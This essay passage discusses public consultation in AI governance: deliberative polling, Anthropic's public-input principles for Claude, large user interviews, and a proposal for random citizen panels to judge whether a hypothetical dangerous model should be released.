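A deliberative poll is designed to get more informed answers than an ordinary survey. Organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, and then survey them again. Meta and researchers at Stanford University used this method in 2023 with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. That poll was about how chatbots should interact with people, which is a very different question from who should be able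 to stop a dangerous model.

The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behavior, and trained an experimental model on the result. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial model Claude 3. The consultation therefore changed a company's decision, but it was a small decision that required almost no sacrifice from Anthropic and that the company could still reverse.

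Anthropic's recent research has involved more people but required less of them. Besides surveying Americans, the company used an automated tool to interview 81,000 Claude users around the world. People who already use Claude are more likely to value it than non-users are, and a dangerous model could harm both groups, so even a very large sample of users can't represent everyone the all-affected principle would include.

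A company could instead give a random group of people the evidence on a hypothetical model like Mythos, including objections from those who would release it. That would take weeks, which is one reason to do it before such a model exists. The group's verdict would restrain the company only if the company had promised to follow it, or at least to explain publicly why it would not.
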